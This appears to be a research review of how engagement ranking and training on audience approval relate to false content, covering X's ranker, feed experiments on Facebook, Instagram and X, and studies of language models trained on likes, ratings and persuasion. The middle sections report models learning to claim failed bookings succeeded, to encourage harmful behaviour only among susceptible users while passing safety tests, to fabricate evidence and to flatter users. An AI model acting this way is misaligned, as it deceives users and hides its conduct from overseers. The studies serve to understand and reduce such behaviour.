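Source ratings describe only publishers, so Li and Gao also checked individual claims. They had a language model rate 400 labelled posts as misleading, unclear or not misleading, without seeing the credibility ratings of the linked sources. The gate moved the misleading posts down slightly less than the others.

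They repeated the check with Community Notes, which X users write to correct or add context to posts. Of the 851 posts in the data with a note, users had marked 805 as misleading. Posts with notes relied *less* on likes and reposts than similar posts with as much engagement, so the gate would slightly favour the posts with notes.

This is the paper's most important result on false content, and it counts against the proposed remedy. Li and Gao accept that the gate does not detect misinformation, and say that predicted engagement is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. Adding a text classifier trained on the 400 rated posts did help demote misleading ones, and with a small weight it did so without undoing the gate's effect on low-credibility sources. Li and Gao call this a proof of concept because they had so few rated posts for training.

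Misleading posts may attract many replies because people want to correct them or argue. Replying takes more effort than pressing a button, but a reply can be just an insult. Li and Gao support their distinction by showing that longer posts and posts by well-known authors get proportionally more replies, and that angry posts get slightly more reposts, but they did not examine the content of the replies.

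A gate that rewards predicted replies could easily favour ambiguous content if uncertainty makes people comment. In the earlier example, the clip of the swaying bridge had a 4% chance of a reply, compared with 1% for the council notice, perhaps because people wanted to ask whether the clip was real. Under X's 2023 weights, the clip scores 0.64 and the notice 0.205. With θ at 1 and the scale at 0.5, the gate lowers these scores to about 0.18 and 0.03, so the clip's score goes from about three times the notice's to about six times.

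### What the simulation leaves out

Li and Gao trained the ranker once and kept it fixed, so their results describe the immediate effect of a new formula. On a live platform, the gate would change which posts people saw and reacted to, and the ranker would then learn from those reactions. Creators would also adapt. Li and Gao expect the gate to be hard to manipulate because replies take effort to write, but a creator can get many genuine replies by asking a provocative question.

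X appears to have encountered this problem already. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 thread based on an AI-assisted reading of the latest code, Mick reports that X now labels posts that push people to reply. According to X's description, predicted replies don't count towards a labelled post's rank, although Mick could not confirm that this rule was active. X had also built a rule, still switched off, to lower the score of some posts with more than seven reposts per 100 likes. That rule would be a poor way to target unreliable sources, because the matched election posts averaged about 46 reposts per 100 likes in the low-credibility group and 40 in the other, both well above that threshold.

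There is no known published reply to Li and Gao's paper, but other analyses of X's code describe parts of the ranking process that their reconstruction omits. It covers four reactions and leaves out replies that the post's author engages with, which had more than five times the weight of ordinary replies. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X's August 2026 system makes about sixty predictions for each post. The system then adjusts the post's total score, for example by multiplying it by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the account, and separate rules can remove the post altogether. Any of these steps could affect low-credibility posts more than the formula does.

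The 2023 weights may not have been in use when people wrote the 2024 election posts. According to Mick, X changed the weight for "not interested" four times between August and December 2026. Bekavac and Mayer add that outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. They suggest that researchers request the missing values under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives approved researchers access to some platform data.

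The rebuilt ranker also uses supervised learning, not RL, so the study provides no evidence about user tampering. The point about substitution still applies to RL if the reward is a weighted sum of reactions. A policy could then get the same reward from many likes as from a few replies, and training would favour whichever was easier to get.

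## Language models trained to win an audience

A recommender such as X's ranker can promote only existing posts. A language model trained on audience reactions can write new ones, so it could supply whatever a feed rewards. Meta already uses such a model for advertising. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, which suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. In a ten-week A/B test on almost 35,000 US advertisers, those given AdLlama had a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those given a model trained only to imitate curated ads.

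### Two ways to learn from an audience

To train AdLlama, Meta's engineers collected past ads that differed only in their wording and trained a reward model to predict which version got more clicks. AdLlama then wrote new ads, the reward model scored them, and an RL algorithm made high-scoring wording more likely. The training maximised

predicted appeal − β × drift from the original model − α × length

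The β term discourages the model from moving too far from its earlier way of writing, and the α term counteracts its tendency to write long ads. No term in the formula measures whether an ad is true, although advertisers choose which versions to run and can edit them.

This is policy-gradient RL, the family of methods that includes YouTube's REINFORCE. After each change, the model makes fresh attempts, and the cycle repeats.

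A simpler approach is to fine-tune a model on winning outputs. The model writes several versions, an audience picks one, and the engineers train the model to imitate the winner. They discard the losers, and a narrow win counts as much as an easy one. Both this approach and RL favour whatever the audience prefers. But a single round of imitation mostly reinforces things the model already did sometimes, while repeated RL can change its behaviour much more.

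### Writing news posts for likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used the simpler approach to study what happens when models compete for customers, voters or likes. They use the title for a trade-off in which a model competes more successfully but becomes less honest and less safe.

In the social media task, a model received a news article from a collection of CNN and *Daily Mail* stories and instructions to write a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts". It wrote two posts about each article. Twenty simulated users, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, read both posts, commented on them and chose one to like. Each user had a short biography. The paper's two examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

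El and Zou trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used 1,024 articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. They compared two training methods, neither of which is policy-gradient RL. One imitated the winning posts. The other, called text feedback, also taught the model to predict the users' comments, so that it could learn why a post had won.

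The trained models then competed against their untrained versions. A second AI system, GPT-4o, judged whether each post contained disinformation.

| Model | Training | Win rate above 50%, in points | Posts judged to contain disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | – | 1.66% |
| Qwen | Winning posts | 5.44 | 3.97% |
| Qwen | Text feedback | 7.51 | 4.79% |
| Llama | None | – | 7.78% |
| Llama | Winning posts | 2.82 | 6.64% |
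| Llama | Text feedback | 2.43 | 5.53% |

The paper's abstract reports that a 7.5% engagement boost came with 188.6% more disinformation. These figures are for Qwen trained with text feedback, which beat its untrained version in 57.5% of comparisons. Its disinformation rate started very low and rose from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Llama's rate fell from about 80 posts to 57, although it also became better at winning likes.

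El and Zou report that disinformation increased by an average of 71.1% across both models and both training methods, but this figure averages percentage changes, so Qwen's low starting rate inflates it. The average rate of disinformation rose from 4.7% of posts to 5.2%, an increase of about 11%.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with users described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Both models again received more likes after training with either method. Disinformation rose only for Qwen with text feedback, from 2.70% to 4.79%, and fell in the other three cases. The untrained models' rates also differed between the two experiments, at 1.66% and then 2.70% for Qwen, and 7.78% and then 5.86% for Llama. Rates can therefore vary by one or two percentage points without any training. Qwen produced more disinformation after text feedback with both audiences,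 but the size of the increase is uncertain, and some of Llama's decrease may be due to chance.

The judge also used a narrow definition of "disinformation", flagging only numbers or quantitative claims that were missing from the article. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, but the figure in the post was 80. That is a real error, but the judge would also have flagged a correct figure from another source and passed an invented quotation. The researchers labelled 20 of the social media posts by hand and agreed with the judge on 18, which suggests that it applied this narrow test fairly well.

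Real people judged only the sales task. Thirty-eight participants compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after text-feedback training, and chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The trained model had a similar advantage with simulated customers. Nobody tested whether real people prefer the news posts with added figures, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to penalise fabrication.

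Training for likes made only one of the two small models add more unsupported numbers. This fits the earlier point that leaving accuracy out of the reward does not necessarily reduce it. Exaggeration increased more consistently. Populist language in campaign speeches and misleading claims in sales pitches became more common in both models and with both audiences.

### When users reward a false answer

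An earlier study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), found more extreme behaviour. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each round made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the updated model then held new conversations for the next round. Because it repeats this cycle, the method is closer to policy-gradient RL than El and Zou's single round of imitation is.

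One task shows how such a reward can favour falsehood. A user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails. The user cannot see the failure and usually gives a bad rating if the chatbot mentions an error. Over several rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It earned a good rating immediately, and the conversation ended before the user could discover the failure.

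In another task, simulated users talked to the chatbot about personal problems and temptations, such as drug use. At first, all of them gave higher ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then limited this preference to 2% of users, whose background details suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this small group while giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else. It did so even when the background details did not describe the susceptible users as gullible, as long as something distinguished them from the other users.

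This differs from user tampering because the model exploited traits users already had and did not gradually change them. Most conversations lasted one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten turns, training became too unstable to show whether looking further ahead would make the behaviour worse.

Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. Scores on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) barely changed for many of the harmful models. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the untrained model. A company that checked only average behaviour could easily miss the problem.

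Problematic behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. But the researchers designed the simulated feedback to reward harm, so the study shows that models can find harmful strategies when feedback rewards them. It does not measure how often real users would give such feedback. Real users could also reward harmful behaviour deliberately. According to *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), a small amount of malicious feedback is enough to make a model spread incorrect information.

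### Follow-ups with RL and with real people

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used policy-gradient reinforcement learning and a better test for fabrication. Their models acted as prosecutors in trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count any factual claim the list didn't support as a fabrication.

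The prosecutor had three turns to persuade a juror played by another language model. The reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for using the right format. Wei and colleagues trained several Qwen3 models, including the 8-billion-parameter one that El and Zou had used. When the juror started at 10%, that model initially raised the probability by 37 percentage points on average. After 100 training steps, it raised the probability by 86 points and made more than six fabricated claims per trial, up from about one.

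Fabrication also increased in two tasks that weren't part of the training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. The effect was much larger than in El and Zou's news posts, but the tasks, rewards and measures of falsehood all differed, so the comparison doesn't show that RL is worse than imitation.

Wei and colleagues also asked each model whether its own fabricated claims were true. As training progressed, the models became worse at recognising fabrications, so some of the false claims were probably mistakes rather than attempts to deceive.

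A large study with human participants found a smaller loss of accuracy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with language models that tried to change their minds. The researchers compared two ways of making Llama models more persuasive:

- Using a reward model: at each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies, and a reward model trained on earlier conversations chose the one it predicted would persuade most. Persuasion rose by 2.32 percentage points, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points.
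- Imitating successful conversations: the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. Accuracy rose by 4.89 points, with no significant change in persuasion.

The imitation result suggests that training on audience approval does not always make a model less accurate. The reward model only selected among finished replies, so this was not RL either, but the selection still favoured whichever replies were most persuasive, much as RL would.

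When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive, so falsehood itself did not seem to be what persuaded people. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and conditions that produced more claims also tended to produce less accurate ones. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found that false information was among the tactics most strongly associated with persuading the simulated juror. Simulated jurors may be easier to fool than real people, or fabrication may have accompanied other persuasive tactics.

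Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, a far more capable model. The later version was 3.50 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI had not disclosed what it changed between them, so the comparison can't show that training for approval caused the difference.

These studies rewarded persuasion rather than engagement. No known study has repeated El and Zou's social media experiment with today's strongest models.

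### User feedback in live chatbots

Two companies have described what happened when they trained widely used chatbots on their users' approval. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report an experiment with the Meta AI chatbot. Its users can respond to a message with a heart, and about 0.1% of messages receive one. The engineers chose to train on hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to keep using the chatbot.

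Researchers trained a model to predict when users would leave a heart on a chatbot's response, and used its predictions as a reward alongside existing ones for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, a chatbot trained with a weight of 0.3 on this reward received 28% more hearts than one trained without it, but it had scored lower on helpfulness and safety in testing. Its tone also became bubblier, and too much of this training could produce repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. With a weight of 0.1, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell less.

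OpenAI had a more public failure with an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its initial statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it's unclear from OpenAI's account how much of the problem came from the ratings.

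OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop it. The model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward.

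The case is good evidence that a company can release a model that pleases users in ways the company did not intend. It is weaker evidence about false content, because OpenAI did not report whether the updated model made more false statements. Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief can reinforce it, but much of the behaviour OpenAI described, such as flattery and encouragement, does not have to involve a factual claim.

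### Training against deception

Williams and colleagues tried using GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully before the model trained on them. In the booking task, this stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether the weather was right for the trip. The filter often failed to flag this as harmful.

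They also mixed in examples from standard safety training. Even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, though they improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. A company using this remedy could wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

Another option is to put deception into the reward. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, trained a model playing an estate agent who wants a buyer to view a house. They knew the truth about five features of each house, and a second model estimated what the buyer believed about them. They measured deception as

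(buyer's final error − buyer's initial error) / number of the agent's messages

Suppose a house has no garage, but the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. If two messages from the agent raise this to 90%, the buyer's error rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the deception score is 0.2. The measure can count misleading hints and omissions as well as false statements, and it matched human ratings of deception better than four other measures did.

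Abdulhai and colleagues used RL to reduce this deception score over whole conversations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the trained model scored 0.11, which is 77.6% lower than the 0.49 of a standard instruction-trained Llama model. But it was also less successful at the sales task, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.53. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations reduced deception less, to 0.25, but kept task success at 0.52. A company that needs its model to sell might prefer the second method.

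Wei and colleagues found the same trade-off with their prosecutors. Telling the models which tactics were unacceptable, or first training them on honest examples, helped at first, but the effect faded as RL continued to reward persuasion alone. Training a model to recognise fabricated claims made it almost perfect at spotting them, but it still used about as many unacceptable tactics as before.

Penalising unacceptable tactics directly worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from a prosecutor's reward for each type of tactic it used, as much as it would gain from a 30-percentage-point rise in the probability of conviction. Combined with clear instructions and honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, the penalty reduced the number of such tactics by 60.5% in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Persuasion still improved by 48.5%, though it had more than doubled when RL rewarded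 persuasion alone. The penalty reduced pressure and threats more than it reduced fabrication and distortion.

Companies that sell access to models can also refuse to train them for some purposes. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected their election task as unsafe but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

The penalties worked because the researchers had a list of facts to check the model's claims against. A platform could do something similar when its model rewrites a news article or an advertiser's text, by checking the rewrite against the original. This would not catch falsehoods already in the original, and a post about an event that nobody has yet verified would be much harder to check.

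## Field experiments that change real users' feeds

Researchers run A/B tests on volunteers' own feeds to check directly whether engagement ranking gives false content more exposure. The largest such test took place on Facebook in late 2020. Contrary to critics' prediction, people whose feeds ignored engagement saw a larger share of posts from low-credibility sources than people with the ordinary ranked feed. But the ordinary feed also included rules against misinformation, which Meta tightened during the experiment.

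### Newest posts first on Facebook and Instagram

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some participants on Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed while the others kept the usual one. The experiment was part of a partnership between Meta, which owns both platforms, and academics studying the 2020 US election. The resulting paper, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), covers 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

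The researchers classed a source as untrustworthy if it had at least two reports against it for misinformation. The team's own summary, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), gives these changes in what people saw:

| Type of content | Average share on Facebook | Change with chronological feed | Average share on Instagram | Change with chronological feed |
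|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources therefore rose from 2.6% to about 4.4% with the chronological feed. The number of these posts people saw probably rose by less, because they also used Facebook less. Participants with the usual feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group thus spent about a fifth less time there than the usual-feed group. If the number of posts viewed fell in proportion to time spent, the chronological group saw about a third more posts from untrustworthy sources.

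The change in ranking had no significant effect on political knowledge, how far apart people were on the issues, or affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party. Some participants may have swapped one ranked feed for another. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that people given chronological feeds spent more time on TikTok and YouTube.

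The exposure result is evidence against the simple prediction that ranking by engagement puts more false content in a feed than a ranking that ignores reactions. But it doesn't show that Facebook's engagement score favoured reliable sources, because sorting by date removed Facebook's demotions as well as the score. Demotions work by moving a post down the ranking, so they have no effect in a chronological feed.

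Sorting by date also favours accounts that post often. If someone follows a friend who posts once a day and a political page that posts thirty times, the page gets thirty of the thirty-one places. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* similarly criticises chronological feeds for having no penalty for "hyper-active attention seekers". A chronological feed is a realistic alternative that some platforms offer, but it is a poor substitute for a neutral feed.

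### Removing reshared posts

In a companion experiment, *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (2023), Guess and colleagues kept Facebook's ranking but removed all reshared posts from some participants' feeds for three months. This time exposure to untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, from 2.6% of the feed to about 1.8%. These participants also clicked and reacted less, and spent about 5% less time on Facebook.

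Resharing therefore helped low-credibility sources reach people, as critics of engagement-driven feeds would expect, but it also spread a lot of reliable reporting. Without reshares, the proportion of political news in people's feeds fell by more than half, and participants knew less about recent news. Guess, quoted by Princeton SPIA, explained that more reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones, so resharing left people better informed on balance.

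The researchers also asked participants how accurate various factual claims were. Iyer reports no measurable change in their answers or in their trust in the media, even though the altered feed had almost a third less content from untrustworthy sources.

### Meta's emergency measures

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranked feed during the chronological-feed experiment. The experiment's own paper did not report them. Meta designed them to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election, when false claims of voter fraud were spreading. The comparison group may therefore have seen less untrustworthy news than usual.

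Bagchi and colleagues looked for the effect in a separate Meta dataset that records how often users viewed links. They rated more than a thousand news sources using Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses outlets' factual reporting. Untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the period from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021. NewsGuard's ratings gave similar results.

They conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds, but a rough calculation suggests that the changes don't explain all of it. Exposure was lower on 51 of the experiment's 91 days. Without a 24% drop on those days, untrustworthy sources would have made up about 3.0% of the ordinary feed over the whole experiment, still well below the 4.4% in the chronological feed. To explain the entire gap, the changes would have had to cut the share by more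 than 70% on those days.

This calculation assumes that the measures did not affect the chronological feed and that the 24% figure is right. Bagchi and colleagues are cautious about the figure. Their dataset covers only links shared at least 100 times, whereas Guess and colleagues counted all posts by sources with repeated reports against them. The exact timing of most of the emergency changes isn't public. A surge in election misinformation could also have affected the estimate.

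Guess and colleagues acknowledged that replacing Facebook's ranking with something other than a chronological feed might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues answer that the ranking itself changed, which they think affects the study's validity as well as its conclusions. Their criticism is stronger on how far the findings generalise than on the comparison itself, because random assignment still makes the experiment a fair test of a chronological feed against the ranked feed Facebook ran that autumn. The experiment is much weaker evidence about Facebook in an ordinary month, when fewer of these protections were in place.

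If the emergency measures did cause the drop, the episode is also evidence that a platform can reduce exposure to unreliable sources while still ranking by engagement. Bagchi and colleagues report that some Facebook employees said the company later withdrew the measures for the sake of growth. They add that platforms don't have to announce changes to their ranking, so a company that knew researchers were studying it could temporarily improve its feed.

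### Removing unreliable sources

A third experiment from the Meta partnership is the most directly relevant to whether exposure to false content makes people worse at telling true from false. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) kept the ranked feed but removed content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation.

The researchers first measured how much content from untrustworthy sources people normally saw. The University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), by its misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, reports that they analysed 231 million adult American accounts on Facebook and 200 million on Instagram. Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram.

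About 53 million Facebook accounts, or 23%, received nearly 80% of all the content from untrustworthy sources. For the most exposed 2.5% of accounts (almost six million), these sources supplied roughly 60% of the political and social content seen from pages and groups. An average can therefore make the problem look negligible even when many people see a great deal of unreliable content.

Nearly 16,000 people took part in the experiment, and half of them had posts from the untrustworthy sources removed for three months around the election. This cut their exposure by about 70%. The researchers compared the groups on ten preregistered outcomes for each platform, including belief in false claims, discernment, polarisation and trust in the media. They found no measurable effect on any outcome, even among people who had previously seen a lot of content from these sources.

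Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Warsaw's *Content exposure on social media* that most people take little interest in politics and see little of this material. Those who do see it already hold firm views, and may seek out posts that support them. Removing some of the posts would then make little difference, because these people held their beliefs before they saw the posts. The explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it.

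Another possibility is that the change was too small. According to Rizoiu, it removed about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user viewed each day, or roughly 270 posts over three months. People form their political beliefs over decades, and television, family and friends also influence them. Even if seeing many more false posts over several years would weaken someone's judgement, removing 270 of them might not have a noticeable effect.

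The result for heavily exposed people is also less precise. If the volunteers resembled Facebook's users as a whole, only about 400 would be in the most exposed 2.5%, with about 200 in each half of the experiment. A simple comparison of two groups that small can reliably detect only effects larger than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Adjusting for earlier answers or defining high exposure more broadly could improve precision, but a modest effect on a small minority would still be hard to detect.

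Rizoiu also questions how many false posts the study could identify. Meta's partners published only about 300 fact-checks in the US in January 2020, though software matched their verdicts to many more posts and labelled about 180 million pieces of content over the year. Any source the partners had not caught counted as trustworthy. Rizoiu cites an estimate that misleading vaccine content without a fact-checker's label had 46 times the total impact of flagged content. Both groups in the experiment could still see misleading posts that had no label.

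This measure also misses ambiguous content. A staged rescue posted by an account with no history of misinformation would count as coming from a trustworthy source. The null result therefore concerns sources known to spread misinformation repeatedly, and does not show whether a feed full of staged or unlabelled videos makes real ones harder to recognise.

Other studies had similar results on discernment. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics describes another experiment in the partnership, which reduced posts from sources that shared a participant's politics (by about a third, according to Iyer). The reduction had no measurable effect on belief in false claims. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (Garrett, 2026) tracked Americans' online activity in two large surveys. It found no significant link between social media use and a decline in the ability to tell true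 claims from false ones, although it was not an experiment.

The Meta studies also share some weaknesses. People had to volunteer, and only 1.3% of those who saw the invitation to the reshare study agreed to take part. The 2026 paper has thirty authors, twelve of whom are current or former Meta employees. The academics had the final say over what they published and took no money from the company, but they depended on Meta for the data. Michael Wagner, the independent observer the project appointed, judged the studies rigorous but said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

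The experiment would now be harder to repeat, because Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the US in April 2025 and no longer has the ratings that the researchers used to choose which sources to remove. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, as quoted by Rizoiu, warn that exposure to falsehoods "could increase considerably".

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

All the participants in the Facebook ranking experiment already had a ranked feed, so the study could measure only the effect of stopping using one, which could differ from the effect of starting. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both changes on X.

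X lets users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one.

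Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved some of their political views to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, they were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime;
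- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable;
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

Across all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change measurably.

Switching the other way, from the ranked feed to the chronological one, had no significant effect on any of the political measures. A small sample is unlikely to explain this, because this comparison included about three times as many people as the first.

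The accounts that people followed are a better explanation. Participants who started using the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative political activists. Turning the ranking off does not undo those follows, so posts from those accounts also appeared in their chronological feeds. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people assigned to the ranked setting contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

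This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in political attitudes when they turned off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram. Their participants may already have followed the pages and accounts that the ranking had promoted. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from those who accept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as age, education and race, and the difference between turning the ranking on and off remained. They could not rule out other differences between the two groups of users, such as how much they want to control what they see.

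To find out what the ranking promoted, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. The ranked feed's posts had far more engagement, with an average of 13,212 likes compared with 2,781. The mix of accounts was also different:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
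| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative content, from any account | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content, from any account | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The fall in posts from news organisations is the closest the experiment comes to a finding about false content. If activists' posts are less accurate on average than news reports, the ranked feed probably contained more misinformation. But Gauthier and colleagues did not check whether the posts were true, and some news organisations are themselves unreliable. The survey mostly asked about priorities and judgements, so the shift in political views doesn't show that people came to believe false claims or became worse at recognising them.

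The results also can't be attributed to engagement alone. Gauthier and colleagues say such effects depend partly on what a platform's owner wants, and outsiders can't see every rule that X adds to its engagement score.

The changes in whom people followed partly resemble user tampering, because recommendations altered users' later feeds, much as an action alters the state in RL. But nothing in the experiment suggests that X's ranker had learned to change people's politics because this raised later engagement. A system trained only to predict immediate reactions could produce the same pattern if people followed accounts whose posts they liked.

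### What people say they want

Engagement may also be a poor guide to what people want to see, as Kleinberg and colleagues argued with their model of an impulsive user. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023 (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

The researchers recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of posts for each person: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants rated all the posts in random order, without being told which set each came from. The study measured their immediate responses to the two feeds, not the effects of using one for weeks.

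The posts chosen by engagement were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, or by 0.75 for political posts alone. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about their political opponents.

Participants slightly preferred the engagement-ranked posts overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political posts the engagement-ranked ones scored 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Time spent was therefore a misleading measure of which political posts people wanted.

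Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten posts each person most wanted to see, out of the twenty or so already collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one. But partisanship fell mostly because the feed had fewer posts by the other side, and hostility fell mostly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make feeds more pleasant while showing people fewer opposing views. Because the feed drew on only about twenty posts per person, the study can't show whether people would have welcomed more civil posts from their opponents.

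The researchers did not assess whether any of the posts were true, so their results don't show that the angrier posts were less accurate. The results do support one step in the argument that engagement ranking favours false content, which is that the ranking shows users more emotional posts than their choice of accounts alone would. People may not want to see false posts, but they can't use a preference rating to avoid a fake that they believe is real.

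A later experiment shows that changing a feed can affect people within days. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 American X users in July and August 2024. Their browser extension used a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, and moved them up or down in real time. After three days without changes, the researchers altered the treated participants' feeds for a week.

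Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, while those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. Changing the feeds had no significant effect on time spent on X or on how often people liked and reposted.

The results may differ from those of the Meta studies partly because this intervention changed feeds more. Hostile posts made up about 10.6% of participants' feeds before the intervention, and the extension moved down an average of 85 posts per person per day, while Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' experiment removed about three a day on Facebook. The studies also measured different outcomes, and feelings about political opponents may change more easily than the ability to judge facts. A version of the extension that moved posts according to accuracy could test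 both exposure and discernment without a platform's permission, but it would need to recognise false posts reliably as they appeared.

### What comparing individuals leaves out

An experiment that assigns people different feeds can measure how those feeds differ, but not how ranking has changed the whole platform. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking acts as a "selection environment" for creators. As creators adapt, the supply of posts changes for everyone, including people who use a chronological feed.

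Suppose, as an invented example, that 2% of the posts on a platform are false before it starts ranking by engagement. Creators learn that a certain kind of false story does well, and the figure rises to 5%. The ranked feed promotes these stories a little, so that they make up 6% of what people see. Researchers who now compare the ranked feed with a chronological one, where the figure is 5%, will measure an effect of one percentage point, although the introduction of ranking raised exposure by four.

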